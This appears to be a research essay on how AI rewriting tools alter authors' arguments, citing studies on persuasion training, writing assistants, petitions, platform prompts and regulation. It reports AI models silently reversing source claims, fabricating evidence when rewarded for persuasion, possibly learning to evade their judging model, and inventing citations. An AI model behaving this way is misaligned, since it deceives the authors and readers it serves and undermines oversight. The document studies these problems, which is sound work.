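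El and Zou's campaign speeches are the closest to a value message, since each presents a candidate's case to voters. In one example, the untrained model called the candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained models had the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. That could be a change in what the candidate stands for, but the check for populism covered only charged language in the speech, not whether the candidate's biography already contained the same attack.

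Training a model for reader approval should alter the values in an argument in the same way as the facts, but only when readers prefer the altered version, and they may not. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, models told to use moral reframing persuaded people less than models simply told to persuade. A model trained for approval might therefore learn to keep the author's original reason and add evidence for it.

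In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents that made claims the models accept or reject. They followed some models through direct preference optimisation, a common stage of training on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. On topics such as health misinformation and social bias, this stage reduced Tulu-3 70B's share of faithful summaries from 90.9% to 36.3%. The share that reversed the source's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

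However, when given a plain request, every model stayed faithful at least 86.6% of the time on historical, moral, political and unsettled scientific questions. Training on preferences evidently doesn't always make models unfaithful. But that training didn't reward them for pleasing the source's opponents, as training on the approval of sceptical neighbours would.

A direct test would start with letters whose authors have listed their commitments. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the rewrites that readers preferred and another on rewrites picked at random, then have people who don't know which copy is which count the commitments kept in each copy's rewrites. No published study appears to have done this.

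### Adding fidelity to the score

Scoring a draft on more qualities doesn't help unless one of them is whether it reflects the author's own views. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that plans an argument around the audience's values, then has a model score the draft for persuasiveness, coherence, factual accuracy, value alignment and rhetorical balance. A draft could score well on all five while giving a reason that is true but that the author doesn't hold.

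One remedy is to subtract points for every commitment a version loses. With the invented ratings above, Version B still wins, 57 to 55, if the penalty is one point per commitment. If the penalty is two points, Version A wins, 55 to 51. A small penalty therefore still lets an unfaithful version win if its changes are popular enough. The alternative is to reject any version that loses a commitment, however popular it is. Both methods would also have to count additions, or Version A could win by including a promise the original never made.

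Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty of this kind in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and tried to convince a simulated juror using a fixed list of evidence. Any evidence not on the list counted as fabricated. This test is closer than a fact check to measuring fidelity to an author, because it compares the model's argument with a given text.

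When the researchers rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six with a sceptical juror. They then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 kinds of misconduct a model used, with the juror's belief in conviction measured from 0 to 1. This reduced the number of kinds used per trial by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B. The models still became more persuasive, by 27.3% and 26.0%, but much less than without the penalty. The best results came from first training Qwen3-8B on clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini, which cut misconduct by 60.5% and increased persuasion by 48.5%.

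The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion of the evidence. This may be partly because it applied only once per trial to each kind of misconduct, so a second fabrication added no further penalty. The same model also played the juror, imposed the penalties and judged the final results, so the prosecutors may have learned partly to avoid detection by that model.

Instructions were less reliable. When Wei and colleagues listed the forbidden tactics in the prompt but still rewarded only belief, the models identified those tactics in their written reasoning and used them anyway. Training the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it but hardly reduced misconduct. Similarly, an AI that can tell an author which commitments it has dropped may keep dropping them if its training rewards only approval.

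*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) trains a model to suggest edits that make rude or unclear arguments more appropriate for a discussion. It uses something closer to a minimum standard, under which each edit must keep the sentence's embedding close enough to the original, preserve fluency and resemble the way people edit. The researchers scored the argument's appropriateness after applying only the edits that met all three conditions, so an edit that failed couldn't raise the score.

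This approach could carry over to audience approval, but the similarity test would need to be stricter, because replacing "on balance" with "plainly" probably changes a sentence's embedding very little. Ziegenbein and colleagues also found that the model needed several rounds of editing to make arguments nearly as appropriate as full rewriting did. Each round starts from the previous round's text, so small changes in meaning could add up unless the system also compares the final version with the author's original.

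## Experiments with authors: what they notice, correct and approve

An author who reads an adapted version before sending it might catch changes that an automatic check would miss. For example, the author knows whether "plainly" overstates their confidence, which a classifier can't determine. But reading only helps if authors notice such changes and care enough to correct them.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in five studies, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In three, a total of 2,939 British adults wrote political opinions and then reviewed an AI's versions. The other two measured how the AI's versions affected readers.

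### Two versions of the same opinion

In the main study, 1,501 writers each received three political propositions, drawn at random from a list of 100. One on the list was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

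The researchers then gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o. A model that received only the rating or the bullet points wrote a new paragraph. A model that received the full paragraph had to "rewrite" or "improve" it without changing its length. None of the models was told to write for a particular audience.

The writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. They then said whether they would rather use that paragraph or their own to explain their opinion to someone.

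Another 10,017 people, who weren't told that an AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, from the clarity of the text to the writer's likely income. About ten people rated each paragraph. The researchers compared the ratings of each writer's two paragraphs and called any systematic difference a distortion. This definition is much broader than alteration, since it includes a text that only becomes clearer.

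### What the writers corrected

Writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs. A typical edit left the text 96% the same, measured character by character, though even a one-word edit can matter.

In 63% of cases the writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, and in another 21% they liked both equally. Convenience can't easily explain this, because they had already written their own. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it better reflected their opinion.

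The editing figure is harder to interpret than the preference figure. Leaving a paragraph alone is the quickest way to finish a paid survey, so writers may have barely read some of the 77% of paragraphs they left unedited. They also hadn't chosen their topics and wouldn't have to answer a neighbour's questions about the result. Most reported caring about the issues, and the main findings held when the researchers excluded topics that a writer knew or cared little about. But Röttger and colleagues accept that people might check a text more carefully when more depends on it.

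### How readers saw the writers

The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, because they would probably not have used the AI's version. Readers still saw a difference on all 29 attributes. The researchers had also asked the writers to rate how acceptable they would find various changes, with 0 meaning strong objection and 50 meaning mixed feelings. The table compares four of the changes with these ratings.

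| Effect of the AI's version | Change in readers' ratings, out of 100 | How acceptable writers found it, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Text seems more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Text seems clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Text seems more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Writer's political opinion seems more extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed 7.8 points more confident and slightly less open to changing their minds. They seemed more optimistic and less angry, which may not suit someone writing to protest a hospital closure. Readers also took them to be better educated and better off.

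Confidence rose most for writers who had sounded unsure. Those with some of the least confident paragraphs gained about 18 points, while those who already sounded very confident gained fewer than three. Some of this gap may be luck, because a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers would tend to score higher the second time anyway. But the AI's paragraphs also varied less in how confident they seemed, which luck would not explain. An author who writes "on balance" on purpose is therefore among those whose apparent confidence the AI is likely to raise most.

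The AI changed readers' ratings less when it had more to work from. Across 20 attributes rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only the writer's rating, 10.2 when it was given the bullet points, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. These averages include welcome changes, such as greater clarity, as well as unwelcome ones.

### Warnings about what AI tends to do

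Writers who didn't want to seem more extreme might have approved text that made them seem so because they didn't know that AI has this effect. Röttger and colleagues tested this explanation with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on the group, the warning mentioned two unwelcome effects (seeming more extreme and less open to changing one's mind), two welcome ones (seeming clearer and more relevant), or all four.

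None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time.

The researchers go a little too far in concluding that ignorance probably isn't why writers accept these changes. The warning described what AI tends to do, not what it had done to the writer's own paragraph. A writer could reread the paragraph, see that it argued for the right side, and decide that it was an exception. To give informed assent, writers need to know the specific changes, such as that "on balance" became "plainly". The results give little reason to trust general disclaimers, but they don't show that people would ignore a list of actual changes.

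Alternatively, writers may notice the stronger tone and accept it in exchange for a clearer text. The next study gives this explanation some support.

### Choosing a less extreme draft

Röttger and colleagues then tried to stop the AI from making opinions seem more extreme. They recruited 769 writers and gave the models only bullet points, because the effect had been strongest with that input. Each writer received one ordinary AI paragraph and two produced by different methods meant to preserve the writer's stance.

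In one method, the researchers added 113 words to the prompt. They told the model that AI makes opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and instructed it not to distort the writer's position. The effect was 6.2 points with these words and 7.4 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The other method, called reranking, had the model write several drafts and picked one automatically. It relied on two reward models, which are models trained to predict a rating. From readers' ratings in the main study, one had learned to predict how strongly a draft would seem to oppose or support the proposition, from 0 to 100. The other used a writer's bullet points to predict how readers would rate that writer's own paragraph. The system then compared how far each prediction was from the midpoint:

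δ = |predicted stance of the draft − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph − 50|

A positive δ means that the draft seems more extreme than the writer's paragraph would. The system multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if δ was positive and by 0.448 otherwise, because more writers objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate. It chose the draft with the lowest result. Here is an invented example for a writer whose own paragraph has a predicted stance of 70.

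| Draft | Predicted stance | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | +12 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 75 | +5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 64 | −6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Among the three drafts in favour, the system would pick draft 3, although draft 2 is slightly closer to the writer's stance. Draft 4 argues for the other side but has the lowest penalty of all, because the formula compares only how extreme the texts are. A model that has seen the writer's reasons should rarely produce such a draft. Still, a system for adapting real letters would need a separate check on which side the draft takes, and another on its reasons.

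Reranking cut the polarising effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. It also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's paragraphs to their own, from 58.9% to 48.8%.

The drop probably occurred because reranking also removed some of the changes that writers liked. The gains in confidence and clarity both shrank by about 27%, and the gain in apparent knowledge by 17%. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find them confident and clear, so a method that reduces one impression tends to reduce the others. As Röttger and colleagues point out, this gives AI companies little incentive to make their writing assistants less distorting. A company that trained its assistant on authors' preferences could produce one that exaggerates their opinions, much as training on readers' approval can favour unfaithful versions.

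### Trust and persuasion

An author might accept some exaggeration if it won over more readers. For the last two studies, the researchers selected pairs from the main study, each made up of a writer's own paragraph and the AI's version of it. They chose the 200 pairs in which readers' impressions had changed most and the 200 in which they had changed least.

To measure trust, the researchers gave 802 readers 20 pence for each paragraph and asked them how much of the money to pass to its author. They told readers that the author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so passing on more money showed more trust. To measure persuasion, they asked 7,996 other readers to rate their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The table shows how much better the AI's versions did than the writers' own.

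| Advantage of the AI's version | Overall | Least changed pairs | Most changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money passed to the author, in pence | 1.56 | 0.58 | 2.49 |
| Shift in readers' agreement, in points out of 100 | 1.41 | no reliable difference | 2.87 |

The AI's versions were more persuasive only where they had greatly changed readers' impressions. The study can't show that exaggerating people's opinions made them more convincing, because the researchers ranked the pairs by the average change on 20 attributes, including how informative and clear the text seemed. A pair could be in the most changed group because the AI had turned a vague paragraph into a well-informed one, even if the opinion stayed the same.

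The AI also tended to change weak paragraphs more than strong ones, so the originals in the most changed group were probably easier to improve on. A better test would vary how extreme a paragraph sounds while keeping its facts and clarity constant. If the facts explain the advantage, as Hackenburg and colleagues' conversation experiments suggest they might, the refugee author could add evidence and keep the phrase "on balance".

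### A distortion or a better statement

People often struggle to say what they think, so an author who prefers the AI's wording may have found a better statement of their view. Suppose a writer's real position on a proposition is 80 out of 100. They write a hesitant paragraph that readers place at 70, and the AI writes one that readers place at 78. The AI's paragraph is more extreme than the writer's own but closer to their real position, so the writer would be right to say that it better reflects their opinion.

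Röttger and colleagues have some evidence against this as a general explanation. They asked writers and readers the same questions, such as how confident the writer was, and found that AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate. So the AI doesn't seem, on the whole, to have revealed views that the writers had expressed badly. But this result is an average, and the AI may still have helped many of the writers. Writers and readers may also use a scale differently, so that a writer's 70 for confidence means the same as a reader's 60.

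Researchers could test the explanation more directly by showing writers how readers had rated the two paragraphs, without saying which ratings were for which paragraph, and asking which set described them better. If a writer who preferred the AI's paragraph chose the ratings of their own, they probably liked the AI's wording without noticing its effect on readers. If they chose the ratings of the AI's paragraph, it may well be a better statement of their view.

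The researchers could also ask each writer about the changes one at a time, for example whether the case holds "plainly" or only "on balance". The answers would be more convincing if the writers gave the same ones some weeks later, without seeing either paragraph.

Readers rated how the opinion and the writer came across, but not whether the reasons were the writer's own. Even if readers understood the writer's stance accurately, the reasons would remain unchecked. The writers had listed their reasons as bullet points, so researchers could count how many remained in the paragraphs the writers approved.

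### When drafting changes the author's view

The delay in that test matters because reading or using an AI's text can change what the author thinks. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, and several colleagues studied this effect in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

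The suggestions affected what people wrote and how they answered a survey about social media afterwards. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, examined how this happens. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written a similar post with a biased assistant, replaying the session to prompt their memories. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment, including 462 in which people wrote without AI.

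The suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often while people were still working out what to say. Participants then stopped looking for their own idea and started judging the one on the screen. Many accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it or found nothing wrong with it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". The post then covered fake news, mental health and harassment, which the participant had not meant to discuss.

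In the larger set of sessions, people with an assistant took an average of about 31% of their text from it. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. This link between suggestions and topics remained when the researchers accounted for the text people had accepted. Some interviewees had put a suggested idea into their own words and others had argued against a suggestion they rejected, so the AI influenced what they wrote about in both cases.

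Participants edited the suggestions they accepted, but mostly kept the AI's framing. One deleted "overall" from the suggestion that "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. Bhat and colleagues describe the result as a more qualified position. But the sentence seems, if anything, more sweeping without "overall", so the participant's doubt may have led them to make the post sound more certain.

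Nearly all participants felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. One cited the suggestions they had rejected as evidence that the AI hadn't influenced their writing. But participants could choose only among the ideas the AI offered, and they couldn't know what they would have written without it. Two came to trust the assistant so much that they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

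In another recent experiment from Naaman's group, people answered survey questions on subjects such as the death penalty, and some of the people saw biased AI suggestions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that those who saw the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, even if they used none of its text. Telling them before or afterwards that the AI was biased did not prevent this.

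These experiments probably exaggerate the influence of an ordinary writing assistant, because the researchers made the AI argue for one side. Bhat and colleagues used this extreme case to make the process easier to see. The interviews also rely on what 19 people remembered thinking, even if they had finished writing only minutes before. But writers could accept whatever they don't disagree with from any assistant, including one that suggests reasons because they are common or suit the reader.

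This makes approval a weaker test of fidelity. If drafting has changed the author's view, their approval shows only that the letter matches their new view. Röttger and colleagues could compare the AI's text with a rating, a list of reasons and a paragraph that the writer had produced before seeing it. Someone who drafts with an AI from the first sentence has no such record.

### More extreme or more neutral

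Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people's opinions seem more extreme, but Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who chose to rely heavily on a chatbot to write about money and happiness produced more neutral essays. The experiments differed in the task, in what the AI received and in how the researchers measured opinions, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

Röttger's writers responded to a definite proposal, such as compulsory vaccination, that a person can support or oppose. The essay writers had to say whether money leads to happiness, a question to which "it depends" is a natural answer.

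Röttger and colleagues also gave the models each writer's rating, reasons or paragraph, so the models usually had a position to argue for and could overstate it. The essay writers didn't have to tell the chatbot their opinion, so it might describe several views instead of arguing for one.

The measurements differ too. Röttger and colleagues had people rate two texts by the same writer and reported the average difference. Abdulhai and colleagues compared essays by different people and counted the neutral ones. Both numbers can rise at once. For example, on a scale where 50 is neutral, eight of ten writers might be at 70 and two at 60. If an AI moves the eight to 80 and the two to 50, the average distance from neutral rises from 18 points to 24, and the number of neutral texts rises from none to two.

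A neutral essay can also have a very confident tone. An author who had doubts about both sides might approve a text that describes the evidence as clearly mixed. Readers could then judge the author to be more confident than before, even though the text expresses no opinion on which side is right.

An experiment could separate these explanations by first recording people's opinions on one issue, such as a refugee programme. It would then randomly assign some of them to ask an AI to argue for their position and others to ask it an open question about the programme. Human readers would rate all the texts on the same scale. If the open question produced more neutral texts from people with firm initial opinions, the way they asked would be at least partly responsible for the neutrality.

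## Observations of rewriting tools in public use

Since 2023, Change.org, a website where anyone can publish a petition and collect signatures, has offered people starting petitions an AI writing tool. They type a short description of their cause, and an OpenAI model returns a full draft. They have usually chosen their cause and want to win, whereas the writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments hadn't chosen their topics, and little depended on what they approved.

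### Petitions before and after the tool

Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 for *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Change.org gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada its AI tool ten weeks before it reached Australia, so the researchers could use Australia to estimate what would have happened elsewhere without it. Simply comparing petitions written with and without AI would have been misleading, because people who choose the tool may differ from those who don't.

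This method is called difference-in-differences. If the typical petition grew by 57 words in the three countries and by two words in Australia, the estimated effect of access would be 55 words. The method assumes that without access, petitions in all four countries would have followed the same trend, as they had before the launch.

| Measure | Estimated effect of access to the tool |
|---|---|
| Median length | 55 words longer |
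| Median reading level | 1.5 school grades higher |
| Average similarity between petitions, from −1 to 1 | 0.055 higher |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 1.1 points lower, possibly chance |
| Share reaching ten signatures | 4.7 points lower |

The median petition had been 110 words long and grew by half. The most common verbs in titles had been short, such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. The similarity score compares embeddings, so it can't show whether petitions made similar demands or only sounded alike.

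People who rated a sample of petitions found those written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. But petitions written with access were no more likely to attract a first comment or ten signatures. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may lack local knowledge, that readers may suspect AI, or that people may do less to promote a petition they didn't really write. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

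The researchers also followed people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who had the tool only for the second, 30% of first petitions received a comment within 30 days, compared with 25% of second petitions. But the odds of a comment fell at least as much among people who had the tool both times, so gaining access doesn't clearly explain the drop. There is no sign on Change.org of the extra support that might lead an author to tolerate some alteration.

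### What petition starters meant to say

The data include only the published petitions, not the descriptions people typed or the petitions they would have written alone. The extra 55 words might express reasons people already had but struggled to put into words, or reasons the AI supplied. Even a change of verb could matter. In an invented case, "Stop the closure of our library" might become "Implement a sustainable library strategy", which a council could do while closing that library.

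The study also measured the effect of having access to the tool, not of using it. Corpus and colleagues estimate that writers with access used it for over half of their petitions, so the effect on those petitions was presumably larger than the average in the table.

The Transparency Project, a British group that explains the family courts to the public, compared the input and output of an early version of the tool. A parent had contacted the group to check a claim in her draft petition about Cafcass, the body that advises English family courts on children's welfare. The draft cited a 2018 survey by The Transparency Project, which had never conducted a survey on the subject.

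The group then tried the tool five times. In one attempt, the user asked to make Cafcass more transparent because many parents were dissatisfied, and added that Cafcass had twisted the truth in their own case. The draft petition demanded an oversight committee that included parents. The user had never mentioned a committee, but someone who signed the petition would reasonably think its author wanted one. The draft also cited a survey by a legal publisher, which the group could not trace.

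Five attempts by people looking for errors can't show how often this happens, and Change.org may have improved the tool since. The parent checked her draft but seemed not to realise that an AI had written it, despite an on-screen warning about accuracy.

Change.org says in *Change.org Petition Platform Features and Campaign Workflow* that its AI tool helps first-time users structure "the title, story, and ask". The "ask" is the petition's recommendation, so the AI helps with more than wording. Corpus and colleagues report that by early 2026 the Change.org home page no longer offered some users the option of starting without AI.

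### One instruction on X

The company that runs a tool can change the tool's output by changing a prompt that users never see. While Change.org was testing prompts before its tool's full launch, the style of its petitions shifted sharply. X, formerly Twitter, has published the prompt for its "Explain this post" feature, which uses xAI's Grok to give background on a post. The feature doesn't alter the post, but it can affect how readers understand it.

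Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also ran the audit of polished posts, used this prompt to test Grok on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok explained each post five times, each time in three one-sentence claims. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimate the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to 38.

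That gap might partly reflect the posts themselves. If the pro-life posts contained more factual claims, for example, Grok could more easily find evidence to support them. The researchers next removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time and compared the results on the same posts, which largely avoids this problem.

The third guideline was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid of unpopular opinions.) This guideline widened the gap by 20 points. Without it, the remaining gap could have been due to chance. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, but Grok may treat the pro-choice position as mainstream.

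This is good evidence that one line in a prompt can favour one side, but it covers only one topic. The posts dated from 2016, and the researchers relied on an AI's labels. A company could put a similar line in the prompt for a rewriting tool, and an author who clicked "improve" would have no way of knowing.

### How small shifts can add up

A platform's editing tool can change many people's posts at once, and those people also read one another's posts. LinkedIn offered such a tool for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of how its effects might spread, based on a standard model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and the model repeats three steps:

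1. Each person writes a post that expresses their current opinion.
2. The AI edits the post, pulling the opinion towards the AI's neutral point, which is the one opinion it would leave unchanged.
3. Each person forms a new opinion from the one they started with and the edited posts of their neighbours in the network.

In the simplest version, the formulas are:

edited opinion = m × current opinion + (1 − m) × neutral point

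new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited opinions

Here m is the weight the AI gives to the author's opinion, and λ is how stubborn people are. The average can weight some neighbours more than others.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.40, slightly against a proposal. Without AI, nobody would have a reason to change their opinion. Let m be 0.9, λ be 0.3 and the neutral point be 0.80. The first edited posts express an opinion of 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44. After reading them, everyone moves to 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.428, which is the starting point for their next posts.

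| Round | What people think | What their edited posts express |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.440 |
| After one round | 0.428 | 0.465 |
| After two rounds | 0.446 | 0.481 |
| After three rounds | 0.457 | 0.491 |
| In the long run | 0.476 | 0.508 |

The first edit shifts each post by only 0.04, but people's opinions eventually move by 0.076, nearly twice as much. Everyone is still slightly against the proposal, but all their posts end up slightly in favour of it.

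Opinions stop moving because people keep returning to their initial view. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the long-run shift equals the first edit's shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example, the long-run shift is about 1.9 times the first edit's. With more stubborn people, at λ = 0.6, it would be only about 0.6 times. Small biases therefore grow only if people are fairly easy to influence.

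The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the changes that Gemma 3 12B had made to human posts. The largest shift in average opinion, 8.9 times the initial bias, occurred when 60% of users let the AI edit everything they wrote about abortion. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn.

The network was real, but the opinions and the influence were simulated. In the model, readers take an edited post as the author's own view, but real readers may discount posts that sound machine-written. Nobody has measured this effect on a working platform. The model also reduces each message to one number, so it can't represent an edit like Version B's, which keeps the recommendation but replaces a duty with an argument about jobs.

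### Letters in other people's names

In some recent American campaigns, officials received messages in the names of people who say they never wrote or approved them. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, rejected fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees through CiviClick, which sells AI-powered advocacy software.

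According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the district asked a small sample of the named senders whether they had sent or authorised the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that these three might have forgotten, and said that AI did not write the letters in this campaign. The district considered five replies too few for a firm conclusion.

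The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) describes a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written letters sent in their names through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI-written letters. The business group behind the campaign denied using AI.

These cases are evidence that campaigns may have used people's names without consent, but not that an AI changed anyone's argument. None of them includes an original text by a named sender to compare with the letter.

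Software that writes a different letter for each supporter can mislead officials about supporters' reasons, even when everyone consents. A council that receives 20,000 identical letters can tell that the campaign wrote them and the residents only added their names, but if every letter is different, officials may take the reasons in each as the sender's own. A resident who agreed only to oppose a fee could then seem to hold a value they had never considered.

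### Which rules protect the author

In August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 1159, which the Los Angeles Times describes as a ban on deliberately using AI to make it look as if someone had contacted a public body when they hadn't. The bill still needed the governor's signature. It would protect people whose names a campaign used without asking, but probably not someone who agreed to send a letter without noticing that an AI had changed the reasons in it, because that person did contact the agency.

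In the European Union, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Political adverts must carry a label and identify their sponsor, and campaigns need people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online. These rules protect readers, but they don't require a campaign to give every group the same reasons or cover a private person's letter to a neighbour.

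Two other EU laws cover AI and online platforms more generally. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, write that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act do not directly address the ways AI can shape opinion by drafting, editing or explaining posts. The underlying paper by Tsirtsis and colleagues, with the same five authors, gives a more cautious legal analysis:

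- The AI Act requires companies to document and evaluate their general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether they must test if a model pushes users' texts towards one side.
- Its stricter rules for high-risk systems cover AI intended to influence votes, and a tool for improving posts has no such stated purpose. (The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.)
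- The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to free expression and civic discourse. A court might count biased rewriting among them, but the researchers doubt it and say that the harm still needs to be established.

The AI Act also requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This rule too is mainly for readers, and the reviewer may be someone at a campaign group rather than the supporter whose name appears on the letter.

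Copyright law comes closer to protecting authors. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets them object to distortions of their work that would harm their honour or reputation. This right could help an author whose article a campaign rewrote without permission. But an author who asked for the rewrite, approved it and sent it would struggle to hold anyone else responsible.

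## How an author can check an adapted version

An author who approves an AI's rewrite will have to answer for it, so they need to find any alteration before they send it. They can check in six steps:

1. Before seeing any draft, list the commitments in the original and mark those that may not change.
2. Look for each commitment in the new text, then ask of each claim in the new text whether they accept it.
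3. Have someone who hasn't seen the original read the new text and describe its position, reason, strength and cost.
4. Ask that reader what the text implies about new cases.
5. Lay the versions for different audiences side by side.
6. Ask whether they would sign every version in front of all the audiences at once.

No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure. Research on medical notes supports listing commitments and checking them one by one, and a small experiment supports using a human reader. The last three steps are based only on reasoning.

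### Why the author needs a list

AI models are poor at telling whether an adapted version leaves anything out, even when given both texts, though asking one would be the quickest check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied software that drafts a medical note from a consultation. Companies often check such notes with an LLM judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. The researchers built 500 pairs, each with an accurate note and a copy with one flaw, either a missing fact or something added or altered.

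A judge tested in eight different setups scored the flawed note below the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time when the flawed note had added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was missing facts. These rates count a tie as half a success, and guessing would give 50%.

In ordinary use, a judge has no accurate copy for comparison. Without one, the design that had done best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags were almost no help in identifying omissions. Telling the judge to look for omissions as well as errors mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete.

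Fox and colleagues think the reason is that an added claim gives the judge a sentence to compare with the transcript, while an omission leaves nothing in the note to examine. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One method of this kind caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

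Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. It may also look better here than it would elsewhere, since the researchers built their test by listing facts in much the same way and use LLM judges in their own business. But a cruder method with different prompts distinguished between the paired notes about as well, which suggests that listing the facts itself helps.

In an earlier and easier test, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) showed 14 models an original and a shortened copy side by side and asked which parts were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that rewards naming the missing parts and penalises naming parts that are still there. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested this way scored at least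 86.

The models in *AbsenceBench* also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a model may not notice when an altered letter lacks only one condition. But the models did better on shorter poems than on longer ones, and the refugee letter is far shorter than any of the poems. Newer models may also do better.

Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the models' scores by 35.7% on average. An author can mark gaps in a similar way with the "compare documents" function in a word processor, which shows every deletion. This works well after a light edit, but if the AI has reworded every sentence, the whole letter will appear as deleted.

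People miss omissions as well. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. An author who checks an adapted version against their memory of the original may do no better.

### Writing the list

The author should write the list before reading any draft, because Bhat and colleagues found that people can adopt points from an AI that they hadn't planned to make. Authors who draft with an AI from the start can still write down their position, their reasons and how sure they are before opening the chatbot.

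Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that dividing a text into claims has no natural stopping point. For example, a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York contains a claim about each state, but it also implies that California exists.

Lists can be too coarse or too fine:

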